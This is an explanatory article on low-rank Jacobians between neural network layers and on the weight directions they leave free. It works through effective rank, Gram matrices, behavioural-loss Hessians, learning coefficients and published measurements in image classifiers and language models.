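# Low-rank Jacobians between neural network layers and the weights they leave undetermined

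## What is a Jacobian between layers, and what does low rank mean?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The Jacobian between two layers is a matrix of derivatives that shows, for a particular input to the network, how fast each number in the later layer changes as each number in the earlier layer changes. If the Jacobian has low rank, some changes to the earlier layer have no effect on the later one, to first order, so the weights that produce those changes have some freedom to vary.

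This matters in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many parameters take no part in the computation and obscure the ones that do.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

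In a fully connected network, each layer passes on a vector of values f, called its activation, for a given input. A weight matrix W turns f into the preactivation p = Wf. A nonlinearity, usually the ReLU, then acts on each entry of p separately to produce the next layer's activation. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each entry of p. Bushnaq and colleagues include the bias in W by giving f an extra entry that always equals 1.

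If W has m rows, then p has m entries, and an output direction of W is a direction in the m-dimensional space that contains p. It can involve one neuron or several. For example, one direction raises the first entry of p and lowers the second by the same amount.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add a shared channel, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. For each token of text, the stream is a vector equal to the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A transformer block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small fully connected network that acts on each token alone. Both read from the stream through a linear map and write back by adding a vector to it. For a matrix W that writes into the stream,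 the added vector is p = Wf. The stream has 4,096 entries per token in Llama 3.1 8B, one of three language models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026).

### The Jacobian and the chain rule

Let y be a vector later in the network, such as the activation of the next layer or the final output. The Jacobian J(x) has one row for each entry of y and one column for each entry of p. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of yᵢ with respect to pⱼ at the input x. Adding a small vector δ to p changes y by approximately J(x)δ, so the Jacobian is a local linear description of what the network does between p and y.

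A network with two neurons shows what "local" means. Let y = ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂), and take an input for which p = (3, 1). Both neurons are on, y is 4, and the Jacobian of y with respect to p is the row (1, 1). The product of that row and the direction (1, −1) is zero, so to first order y does not change in that direction. A step of 0.5 in that direction gives p = (3.5, 0.5), and y is still 4. A step of 2 gives p = (5, −1), which switches the second neuron off, and y is 5. On another input, with p = (3, −2), the Jacobian is (1, 0), and y does not change to first order along the second neuron's axis, (0, 1).

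Between distant layers the Jacobian looks forbidding, but the chain rule breaks it up. If a first function feeds a second, the Jacobian of the whole is the second function's Jacobian multiplied by the first's, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets out in general form. Two special cases cover a fully connected network. The Jacobian of a linear map is simply its matrix. The Jacobian of a nonlinearity that acts entry by entry is diagonal, since each output depends on one input only, a simplification that *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) works through in detail. With ReLUs the diagonal entries are 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. Two further weight layers after p therefore give

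J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x),

read from right to left, where D₁ and D₂ are the diagonal matrices of ones and zeros. The weights are the same for every input. Only the pattern of neurons that are on changes with x.

In a transformer, each factor is the Jacobian of a block that takes the stream h to h + b(h), where b is what the attention layer and the MLP compute. This Jacobian is I + R, where the identity I comes from copying h and R is the derivative of b. Fernando and Guitchounts point out that the identity by itself passes every direction through unchanged. A block that computed nothing would therefore have a full-rank Jacobian. A block erases a direction u only if R cancels the copy exactly, so that Ru = −u. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons that write nearly the negative of what they read, and some attention heads may do something similar. The researchers tentatively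 call this memory management.

A direction can also go unused without any layer erasing it. Suppose that no later block reads u, and that the unembedding, the last matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, does not read it either. Leaving aside normalisation steps, as Elhage and colleagues do, a change along u then passes through every later block unchanged and is lost only when the unembedding is applied. Whether u appears unused therefore depends on where the Jacobian ends. The Jacobian from an early block to the final state of the stream preserves u, but the Jacobian from the same block to the output maps it to zero.

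### Singular values

How strongly a Jacobian responds to each direction can be read from its singular value decomposition. Every matrix J has a set of perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in its input space, the right singular vectors, and a matching set q₁, q₂, … in its output space, the left singular vectors, such that

J vₖ = σₖ qₖ.

The singular values σₖ are non-negative and by convention ordered from largest to smallest. Each σₖ is the gain along vₖ, so a nudge of length 1 along vₖ comes out with length σₖ, pointing along qₖ. Any other nudge is a combination of the vₖ, and each component is scaled by its own gain.

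The right singular vectors with singular values at or near zero are the directions in p that barely affect y. When y has fewer entries than p, some of these directions must exist. For example, a Jacobian from 4,096 entries to a single output has at most one non-zero singular value, so on any one input at least 4,095 perpendicular directions have no first-order effect.

### Four ways of counting

The exact rank of J is the number of singular values that are not zero. By the chain rule, a long Jacobian is a product of short ones, and the rank of a product never exceeds the smallest rank among its factors. Dimensions that one short Jacobian loses on a given input therefore do not come back in the long one. However, exact rank counts a singular value of 0.0000001 the same as one of 100. Measured matrices nearly always contain some noise or rounding error, so their exact rank tends to be full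 whether or not the small singular values matter.

In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli proposed a smoother count for signal processing, where they wanted a quantity that standard numerical methods could minimise. They divided each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, so that the fractions pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ add up to 1 like probabilities. The entropy of these fractions, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is large when they are even and zero when one of them is 1. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy. It lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same size.

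The name "effective rank" now covers several different quantities. Fernando and Guitchounts apply Roy and Vetterli's formula to the squares of the singular values, with pₖ = σₖ² / Σσⱼ². *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the same pₖ but defines effective rank as 1 / Σpₖ², which others call the participation ratio. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists further variants, including rules of thumb for where to cut off a spectrum. The original and squared versions are easy to confuse because the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of the singular values of J. Applying the original formula to JᵀJ or to a covariance matrix therefore gives the squared version for the underlying matrix.

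Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It too lies between 1 and the exact rank. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work because, unlike exact rank, it changes continuously with the matrix.

These measures can disagree enormously. Take a Jacobian with 4,096 singular values, one equal to 100 and the other 4,095 equal to 1. The exact rank is 4,096, as none of them is zero. The singular values sum to 100 + 4,095 = 4,195, and the strong direction's fraction is 100 / 4,195, or about 0.024. Because ln 1 = 0, the entropy formula collapses to a single correction:

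effective rank on singular values = 4,195 × exp(−0.024 × ln 100) ≈ 3,759.

With squares, the sum is 10,000 + 4,095 = 14,095, and the strong direction's fraction jumps to about 0.709:

effective rank on squares = 14,095 × exp(−0.709 × ln 10,000) ≈ 20.

The stable rank is 14,095 / 10,000, or about 1.4. The table also gives these figures for a second Jacobian, whose singular values are 20 ones and 4,076 zeros.

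| Measure | One value of 100, the rest 1 | Twenty values of 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4,096 | 20 |
| Effective rank, singular values | about 3,759 | 20 |
| Effective rank, squares | about 20 | 20 |
| Participation ratio of squares | about 2.0 | 20 |
| Stable rank | about 1.4 | 20 |

A low effective rank does not by itself mean that some directions have no effect on later layers. Both Jacobians have an effective rank of about 20 when it is computed from squared singular values, but only the second has directions with no effect, 4,076 perpendicular ones. In the first, even the weakest direction passes with gain 1, as it would through a transformer block that computed nothing. Its low effective rank does establish that the response is lopsided. If random nudges fall evenly over all directions, about 71% of the squared length of the response lies, on average, along a single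 output direction.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, ran into the same problem with weight matrices, which they wanted to compress. Stable rank can stay near one when one singular value is much larger than the rest, even if many directions are active, so they chose Roy and Vetterli's unsquared measure instead. In their language models, cutting each weight matrix down to its effective rank preserved quality, and cutting further degraded it sharply. This result is for weights trained in their particular way and does not necessarily apply to Jacobians.

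A more basic problem with all these summaries is that they don't depend on scale. If every singular value is multiplied by 0.001, the figures in the table stay the same, but a direction that had gain 1 now has gain 0.001. To decide whether a direction is ignored, we have to compare its own gain with a stated threshold.

The exact rank of a product is never higher than the rank of any of its factors, but the smooth measures also lack this property. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that stable rank satisfies none of the fundamental properties of rank, and that multiplying by an invertible matrix can change it drastically. If the Jacobian in the example above is followed by another that shrinks the one strong direction by a factor of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, all 4,096 singular values of the product equal 1, and the stable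 rank rises from 1.4 to 4,096. A low stable rank in one block therefore does not limit the stable rank of the whole stack.

### From one input to a dataset

All of this concerns one input at a time, and the two-neuron network has already shown that the unresponsive direction can differ between inputs. Weights do not change from input to input, so the directions of interest are those that later layers ignore throughout a dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues find them with the Jacobian Gram matrix. For a dataset of n inputs,

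K = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x).

For any output direction u, multiplying out gives

uᵀKu = (1/n) Σₓ ‖J(x)u‖²,

the average squared length of the response to u. Every term in the sum is a square, so none is negative, and the average is zero exactly when every term is zero. In other words, uᵀKu = 0 if and only if J(x)u = 0 for every input in the dataset. The directions with this property are the eigenvectors of K with eigenvalue zero, together with their combinations.

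The Jacobian is squared before averaging so that responses of opposite sign don't cancel. If u pushes the output up on half of the inputs and down by the same amount on the other half, the mean of J(x) sends u to zero even though the network responds to u on every input. A direction can still have a small average squared response and a large effect on a few inputs. If its gain is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the others, then uᵀKu = 0.0001, and anyone who uses a threshold instead of exact zero could easily discard it.

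Bushnaq and colleagues state that if the Gram matrix K for one later step loses rank, K for the whole stretch from an earlier layer must lose rank too. This is true for each input taken separately, but it can fail for a dataset. In the two-neuron network, the last step adds the two activations, so changing them along (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged on every input. Suppose the dataset has two inputs, one that switches on only the first neuron and one that switches on only the second. The Jacobians of the output with respect to the preactivations are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is zero along a direction where the other is not, so K for the whole stretch is half the identity matrix, which has no zero eigenvalue.

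## Why does a direction that later layers ignore leave earlier weights free to change?

A weight matrix W affects the rest of the network only through its output p = Wf, where f is the input activation. Suppose later layers ignore a direction u of p on every input in a dataset. Adding uvᵀ to W, for any fixed vector v, moves p only along u, by a distance that depends linearly on f, so it has no first-order effect on the network's output for those inputs. If W takes 4,096 inputs, v has 4,096 entries, so each ignored direction gives 4,096 independent directions in which W can change without a first-order effect.

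Bushnaq and colleagues derive from the second derivatives of a loss function that a direction later layers ignore leaves earlier weights free to change. Their derivation extends to directions that later layers nearly ignore, but having no first-order effect does not guarantee that the weights are free to change.

### The behavioural loss

The training loss is a poor test of whether a weight change is free. Two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss, so a move from one to the other would count as free even though the function had changed. Training also often stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and then some small changes would lower it. Bushnaq and colleagues instead compare the changed network with the original, using what they call the behavioural loss:

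L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖y_θ(x) − y_θ*(x)‖².

Here θ* is the list of all the weights in the trained network, θ is a changed list, and y_θ(x) is the output of the network with weights θ on input x. Nobody trains a network on this loss. It is never negative and is zero at θ*, so θ* is always a minimum, however badly the network performs. At any other θ, the loss is zero only if the outputs match those at θ* on every input in the dataset, though they may still differ on other inputs.

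At a minimum the slope is zero, so the second derivatives determine how the loss starts to grow. The matrix of second derivatives is the Hessian H, and for a small weight change Δθ,

L_B(θ* + Δθ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

The Hessian of an ordinary loss contains second derivatives of the network itself, which are awkward to work with. In the behavioural loss each of them comes multiplied by the difference between the changed output and the original output, and at θ* that difference is zero. Only first derivatives remain. If gₖ(x) is the vector of derivatives of the k-th output with respect to all the weights, then

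H = (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ gₖ(x) gₖ(x)ᵀ.

This is a Gram matrix, like K in the previous section, so ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ is zero only if no output responds to Δθ, to first order, on any input. (The published formula omits the factor of 2, which makes no difference to which eigenvalues are zero.)

Using squared differences to measure changes in behaviour slightly affects which weight directions count as free. A language model outputs a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score changes the squared difference but not the probabilities. It therefore doesn't change a behavioural loss based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Hessian of this loss has an extra matrix between the two gradients, which *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025)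 gives as diag(σ) − σσᵀ, where σ is the vector of probabilities. This matrix sends a uniform shift of the scores to zero, so a few weight directions can be free under the KL divergence but not under squared differences. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the KL version and expect the rest of the analysis to be largely the same.

### Jacobian times activation

Each entry of p is a weighted sum, pᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ fⱼ. Raising the single weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises pᵢ by that amount times fⱼ and leaves the other entries of p alone. The Jacobian then converts the change in pᵢ into a change in the output, so

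∂yₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = Jₖᵢ(x) fⱼ(x).

When many weights change at once, these effects add up. A change ΔW alters the output by J(x) ΔW f(x), to first order.

Now take ΔW = t u vᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is t uᵢvⱼ. The vector u has one entry for each row of W, v has one entry for each column, and t sets the size of the step. This change adds t (v·f) u to p. In other words, p moves along u by a distance that depends on how much of v the activation contains. The output changes by

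t (v·f(x)) J(x)u.

If u is an ignored direction, J(x)u is zero on every input, so the whole expression is zero for any v. If W has d inputs, v can be any d-dimensional vector, so each ignored direction adds d zero eigenvalues to the Hessian.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂), suppose both neurons are on for every input in the dataset, so later layers ignore the direction (1, −1). Choosing v = (1, 0) means raising the weight from the first activation to the first neuron by, say, 0.1 and lowering the weight from the same activation to the second neuron by 0.1. The first preactivation rises by 0.1f₁ and the second falls by 0.1f₁, so their sum stays the same. Choosing v = (0, 1) makes the same changes to the weights from the second activation.

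In a transformer, the same W acts on every token, so the change in the output is a sum of such terms, one per token position. The Jacobians have to include effects on later tokens, because attention carries information forward. If later layers ignore u at every position, each term is zero and the conclusion still holds. Bushnaq and colleagues give the derivation only for fully connected networks, and say it generalises.

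### Activations that span too few dimensions

A similar result holds on the input side of W. Suppose some linear combination of the activations is zero throughout the dataset, so that c·f(x) = 0 for every x. Adding u cᵀ to W then changes p by (c·f(x)) u, which is zero for any u. The vectors c with this property are the zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors of the activation Gram matrix G, the dataset average of f fᵀ. Each one leaves as many weight directions free as W has rows.

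The combination c can exist even when every neuron is active. Suppose that neuron 5 always has the value 3. Then f₅ minus three times the constant activation that carries the bias is always zero, so raising the weight from neuron 5 by 0.2 and lowering the bias by 0.6 cancel out.

In this case the freedom is exact. The step can be any size, because p stays the same and so does everything computed from it. The guarantee is weaker for an output direction that later layers ignore, because p does change and the Jacobian shows only that the output stays the same to first order.

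Both kinds of freedom are specific to a particular dataset. On a new input, the activation might have a component along c, and the weights that read c would then affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes this less of a concern. The training loss has no gradient for the weights that read c, so weight decay pushes them towards zero, and a network with those weights at zero ignores c on new inputs too. The loss also has no gradient for weights that write into an ignored direction, so weight decay pushes those towards zero as well.

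### Counting the free directions

A matrix W with 4 rows and 6 columns has 24 weights. If the activations span 5 of their 6 dimensions over the dataset, and the Jacobians span 3 of the 4 dimensions of p, then there is one output direction that later layers ignore and one input direction in which the activations are always zero.

If we rotate the coordinates of p and f so that these two directions become axes, W is still a grid of 24 numbers. The 6 numbers in one row affect only the ignored output direction, and the 4 numbers in one column multiply only the input direction that is always zero. One number lies in both the row and the column, so at least 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 of the 24 weight directions have no first-order effect on the output, and at most 15 do. In general, the number of weight directions with a first-order effect is at most the rank of K times the rank of G.

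The count is an upper limit because Jacobians and activations can line up in ways that K and G do not record. Return to the two-neuron network and let

W = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]],

with a dataset of two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first gives p = (1, −1) and the second gives p = (−1, 1), so each input switches on a different neuron and K is half the identity matrix, as at the end of the previous section. G is half the identity too, and the formula allows all 4 weights to matter. Yet the two off-diagonal weights affect only a neuron that is off. They can take any negative value without changing the output on either input.

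Weights in different layers can also be free to change together. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the output stays the same, even when K and G have full rank. Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to neurons in the same layer that are on for exactly the same inputs, which they call synchronised. Adding half of the second neuron's preactivation to the first's doesn't change the first's sign, so the next weight matrix can undo the mixing. Each synchronised pair yields two free directions of this kind, provided the incoming weight matrix has full rank.

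Free directions found one matrix at a time cannot always be combined. In the network y = b·a·x, with both weights at zero, either weight can take any value without changing the output as long as the other stays at zero. The Hessian has two zero eigenvalues, but the output changes if both weights become nonzero. The behavioural loss is zero only on the two axes of the (a, b) plane, and most points near the origin are not on either axis.

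### Small eigenvalues and the Kronecker approximation

In a trained network the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the practical question is how far a weight can move before the behavioural loss exceeds some tolerance τ. For unit vectors u and v, a step t along u vᵀ costs approximately

L_B ≈ t² × (1/n) Σₓ ‖J(x)u‖² (v·f(x))².

The average contains two factors, the squared response to u and the squared activation along v. If they vary independently over the dataset, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Write κ for the average squared response, which is the eigenvalue of K when u is an eigenvector, and μ for the average squared activation along v. The loss is then about t²κμ, and the largest allowed step is

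t = √(τ / κμ).

With a tolerance of 0.0001 and μ = 1, a weight can move by 0.1 when κ is 0.01 and by 10 when κ is 0.000001. The second figure is probably too high, since the formula assumes small steps and 10 is far larger than a typical weight. Anyone relying on it would first have to test it by making the change and running the network.

The allowance also applies to only one direction at a time, because under the same assumption the losses from different directions add up. If 1,000 directions each move by their full allowance, the total loss is 1,000 times the tolerance. To keep the total within the tolerance, each can move only about one thirty-second as far.

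The independence assumption comes from work on training algorithms. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) wanted to use second derivatives to train networks faster, but the full matrix of them was too large to handle. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* shows that, for a linear layer, the exact matrix is a sum of Kronecker products over the dataset. The Kronecker product of two matrices contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. The approximation replaces the average of these Kronecker products with a single Kronecker product of the factors' averages. For squared error, those averages are K and G, up to a constant, and together they have about 34 million entries.

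Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. They show that the error depends on third- and higher-order cumulants, which measure how variables vary together beyond what their means and pairwise covariances account for. These cumulants are zero if the activations and gradients follow a joint Gaussian distribution. In a small network partly trained to recognise handwritten digits, the error totalled 2,894 over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, against an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. This supports their account of the error's source, but it doesn't show that the error is small relative to the matrix. They judged by eye that the approximation captured the matrix's coarse structure.

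The assumption can fail in a ReLU network because the activations help decide which neurons are on. In the two-neuron example with two inputs, κ and μ are both ½, so the approximation gives all four weights an average squared response of ¼. The true values are ½ for the two diagonal weights and 0 for the other two.

The error can be much larger when both factors concentrate on the same rare inputs. The direction described earlier has an effect on only one input in 10,000, and its κ is 0.0001. Suppose the activation along v is 100 on that input and 0 on the rest. Then μ is 1, and with a tolerance of 0.0001 the formula allows a step of 1. But the true average of the product is 1, which allows a step of only 0.01. This error cannot occur if J(x)u is exactly zero on every input, because the product is then zero whatever the activations are.

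Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues applied the approximation to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They collected statistics from about 20 million tokens and split each MLP weight matrix they edited into components of the form u vᵀ. They used gradients of the next-token loss, so the gradient covariance replaced K. They ranked each component by the product of its two eigenvalues, which approximates how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and deleted the lowest-ranked components.

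The edited model recited much less memorised text. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, while its logical reasoning and its ability to answer from a supplied passage held up. So the model had been using the low-curvature components, at least collectively. Merullo and colleagues suggest that each memorised passage has sharp curvature in its own direction, which looks flat when the curvature is averaged over many passages.

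This is limited evidence about free directions, because deleting a component is a step as large as the component itself, and the researchers deleted many together. They ranked components by curvature alone, although by the step formula the increase in loss from a deletion also depends on the component's squared size. The experiment therefore shows that small average curvature is not enough to justify large changes in many directions at once, but not that any single low-curvature direction matters much.

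### When zero curvature is not freedom

Even an exact zero eigenvalue of K can fail to give a free direction. Consider a network whose output is

y = p₂ + p₁², with p₁ = wx,

and suppose that the trained weight w is 0. Then p₁ is 0 on every input. The derivative of y with respect to p₁ is 2p₁, which is also 0 on every input, so the first axis of p is an ignored direction. The Hessian duly has a zero eigenvalue for w. But if w moves away from 0, the output changes by w²x² and the behavioural loss becomes w⁴ times the average of x⁴. Take that average to be 1. The loss is then w⁴, and it is zero only at w = 0.

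In a ReLU network, a small enough step along u leaves every output on a finite dataset exactly unchanged, provided no neuron is exactly at its switching point. This is because the map from p to the output is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature until some neuron switches on or off. The range of such steps can be very short if one input puts a neuron close to its switching point. In general, smooth nonlinearities have no such range, and neither do layers that multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, as attention does.

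The freedom w has when the loss is w⁴ can be measured with the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the loss is below ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) usually shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the local learning coefficient λ is the exponent. If the loss is w², it stays below ε for w between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below ε for w between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as 2λ, so that an ordinary weight, with loss w², counts as one.

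| Loss near w = 0 | Second derivative at 0 | Largest w with loss at most 0.0001 | λ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.01 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian is the same for the last two rows, so half its rank is only a lower bound on λ. In the matrix with 24 weights, 9 directions have no first-order effect. Of these, 4 come from the activations and are exactly free. The other 5 write into the output direction that later layers ignore, and higher-order terms may still constrain them. The lowest-order term of a smooth loss that is never negative cannot be cubic, so the next possibility after w² is w⁴. A w⁴ direction adds half an effective parameter, so these 5 directions can add at most 2.5 to the 15.

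Taking the limit ε → 0 causes a practical problem, because a quadratic term then dominates however small its coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms both equal c⁴ at w = c. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), apparently a slip.) With c = 0.1, the crossover is near a loss of 0.0001. At a tolerance of 0.01, the quartic term dominates and w counts as about half a parameter. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the quadratic term dominates and w counts as a full parameter.

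They therefore measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance, without taking the limit. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem. One of their suggestions is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and set the tolerance near the level of variation between them.

### Hebbar's argument from discarded information

Two years earlier, Hebbar (2022) had derived the same kind of Hessian differently in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. He considered a network with N weights and a single output, trained on k examples, and took the gradient of the output on each example with respect to all the weights. Holding the output fixed on one example typically removes one dimension of freedom, so holding it fixed on all k typically leaves N − k dimensions of weight settings that give the same outputs on the training data. If the gradients are linearly dependent,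 some constraints are redundant, and more dimensions may be left. At a perfect fit with squared error, the rank of the Hessian equals the number of linearly independent gradients.

Hebbar added that the gradients can be dependent because networks discard information. If several inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the network performs the same computation for all of them from then on, so the derivatives with respect to later weights are the same. Their gradients can differ only in the entries for earlier weights. If 10 inputs merge at a layer with only 3 weights before it, the gradients span at most 4 dimensions, and 6 of the 10 constraints are redundant to first order. Inactive ReLUs strengthen the effect by setting some of the earlier derivatives to zero. The result is a flat basin, meaning a minimum around which the loss barely rises in many directions. Hebbar expected training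 to favour such minima, other things being equal, because it should reach them from a larger region of weight space.

In a comment on the post, Spencer Becker-Kahn pointed out that the geometry is a standard result, the submersion theorem. The theorem applies when the gradients are independent, but Hebbar was interested in the case where they are dependent. A low-rank Hessian permits a large set of equivalent weights but doesn't guarantee one, as the w⁴ example shows and as Hebbar acknowledged in a footnote.

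Becker-Kahn also noted that the loss can stay constant while the outputs change, and Hebbar agreed that this was possible at an imperfect local minimum. Becker-Kahn further noted that the Hessian formula depends on the choice of loss. Hebbar replied that the ranks are still equal for several common losses, but not if one trains a classifier with cross-entropy and treats its raw scores as its behaviour. In that case, he proposed using the probabilities instead. The behavioural loss later removed the need for a perfect fit, since every network fits its own outputs perfectly.

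A more basic disagreement was about the word "information". Becker-Kahn doubted that low rank has to come from discarded information, and warned that a loose definition of information loss could make the claim a restatement of low rank. Another commenter on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* thought that dependent gradients were a sign of redundant data. Two copies of the same training example have identical gradients even in a network that discards nothing. The mechanism can still hold despite these objections, but a flat basin is not enough to show that a network discards information. The mechanism also guarantees little in a large network, because the weights before a given layer would usually far outnumber the inputs that merge there exactly.

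Lucius Bushnaq objected to counting only the perfectly flat directions. A direction in which the loss rises very gently can contribute far more to the volume of plausible low-loss weights than a steep one, though both add one to the Hessian's rank. He thought a more general version could still hold, in which passing less information through the network makes the basin broader without making it perfectly flat.

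Hebbar's own early experiments went against the idea that training favours high-dimensional solutions. In networks with about 20 weights and 4 training examples, the dimension of a solution set was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. On very small datasets, adding weights made a reduced-rank Hessian less likely. Hebbar wrote that he was "quite confused" by the results, and guessed that larger networks have more of the less-flat basins.

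## How low is the rank of layer-to-layer Jacobians in trained networks?

In the trained networks measured so far, a few directions account for most of a Jacobian's squared gain, and their share grows as the Jacobian spans more layers. Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of 6.7, out of a possible 4,096, for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B together. The published measurements cover the largest gains far better than the smallest, so they don't show that later layers ignore the other directions.

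### Image networks

*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured rank layer by layer in six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two were ResNets, two were transformers, and two relied mainly on fully connected layers. ResNets are convolutional networks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. For each layer, the researchers computed the Jacobian of the layer's activation with respect to the image. The rank of this Jacobian is the number of independent changes to the image that still affect that layer.

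These Jacobians are so large that computing one for part of ResNet-50, on a single image, took more than 150 gigabytes of GPU memory and several days. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the 768 columns for a central patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, and called the rank of this smaller matrix the partial rank. They proved that when the partial rank falls from one layer to the next, the full rank falls by at least as much.

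The proof rests on an identity that also connects their measurements to ignored directions. Let A be the Jacobian from the image to one layer, and B the Jacobian of the next layer. Then

rank(BA) = rank(A) − dim(ker B ∩ im A),

where im A is the set of changes that A can produce and ker B is the set that B sends to zero. If the rank falls by 50, the next layer does not respond, on that image, to 50 independent directions that changes to the image can reach. The identity holds for exact rank and for one image at a time.

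To allow for rounding error, Feng and colleagues counted only the singular values that were at least a certain fraction of the largest. They set that fraction to the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, about 0.00000012, times the number of singular values, which gives about 0.00009 for 768 values. But their pseudocode computes the rank of JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues are squared gains. If they ran it as written, they counted a direction as lost when its gain fell below about 1% of the largest, even if the gain was well above zero. The pseudocode also sets every pixel outside the patch to zero before it takes derivatives, so the Jacobian describes the response near a mostly blank image rather than near the original photograph.

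Partial rank fell with depth in all six networks. At the 16th layer of ResNet-50, the measured rank was 530 before training and 119 after. To check the result without derivatives, the researchers added tiny random noise to 100 images and counted the dimensions in which each layer's activation varied. That count also fell with depth in most of the networks. Rank fell in untrained ResNets even after the researchers removed the downsampling steps, so shrinking layers don't fully explain the drop.

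Feng and colleagues also proved that exact rank cannot increase with depth, because a product of matrices has rank no higher than that of any factor. A second theorem shows that when the layer Jacobians are independent random matrices with Gaussian entries, all singular values of their product except the largest shrink exponentially relative to it as depth grows.

In a wide network, the other singular values can shrink very slowly relative to the first. At a width of 1,000, the formula implies that the second shrinks by 0.05% per layer relative to the first, so it would take about 18,000 layers to fall below the cut-off. The 500th shrinks by about 29% per layer and falls below the cut-off in about 26 layers. A random stack of realistic depth therefore loses many directions by this measure but remains far from rank one.

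Trained layers are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the theorem is a baseline rather than a prediction. Feng and colleagues state a more general version for other random Jacobians but omit a condition it needs. For example, random rotations satisfy the stated assumptions, but their product is also a rotation, so every singular value is 1 and the product has full rank.

Feng and colleagues define the rank of a network as the highest rank its Jacobian reaches on any input. *Learning to Compress* (2024) defines local rank as the Jacobian's average rank over the data, counting only singular values above a fixed ε. A fixed threshold is better suited than a relative one to finding ignored directions. With a relative threshold, a layer can lose rank just because its strongest direction becomes stronger, even though its response to every other direction stays the same.

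### Three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran each model on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sample. For every transformer block, they then computed the full Jacobian of the stream after the block with respect to the stream before it. Because OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from training, the researchers could repeat the analysis on OLMo with its initial random weights.

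To follow a change through several blocks, they multiplied the blocks' Jacobians and computed the product's effective rank from its squared singular values. The table gives the results and two values from a second calculation in their appendix.

| Model | Last block alone | All blocks | All blocks, appendix | Non-normal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 436 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 45.4 |
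| Gemma 4 E4B | not stated | 5.9 | 5.9 | 39.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | not stated | about 42 | 55.5 | 314 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | about 4,006 | about 326 | not stated | not stated |

When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians for Llama and OLMo, they kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step, so no effective rank computed this way can exceed 512. Llama's 436 for the last block is close to that limit, and the true value could be far higher. The 326 for untrained OLMo is subject to the same limit, but the 4,006 came from a full decomposition, so the truncation may explain part of the drop between those two figures.

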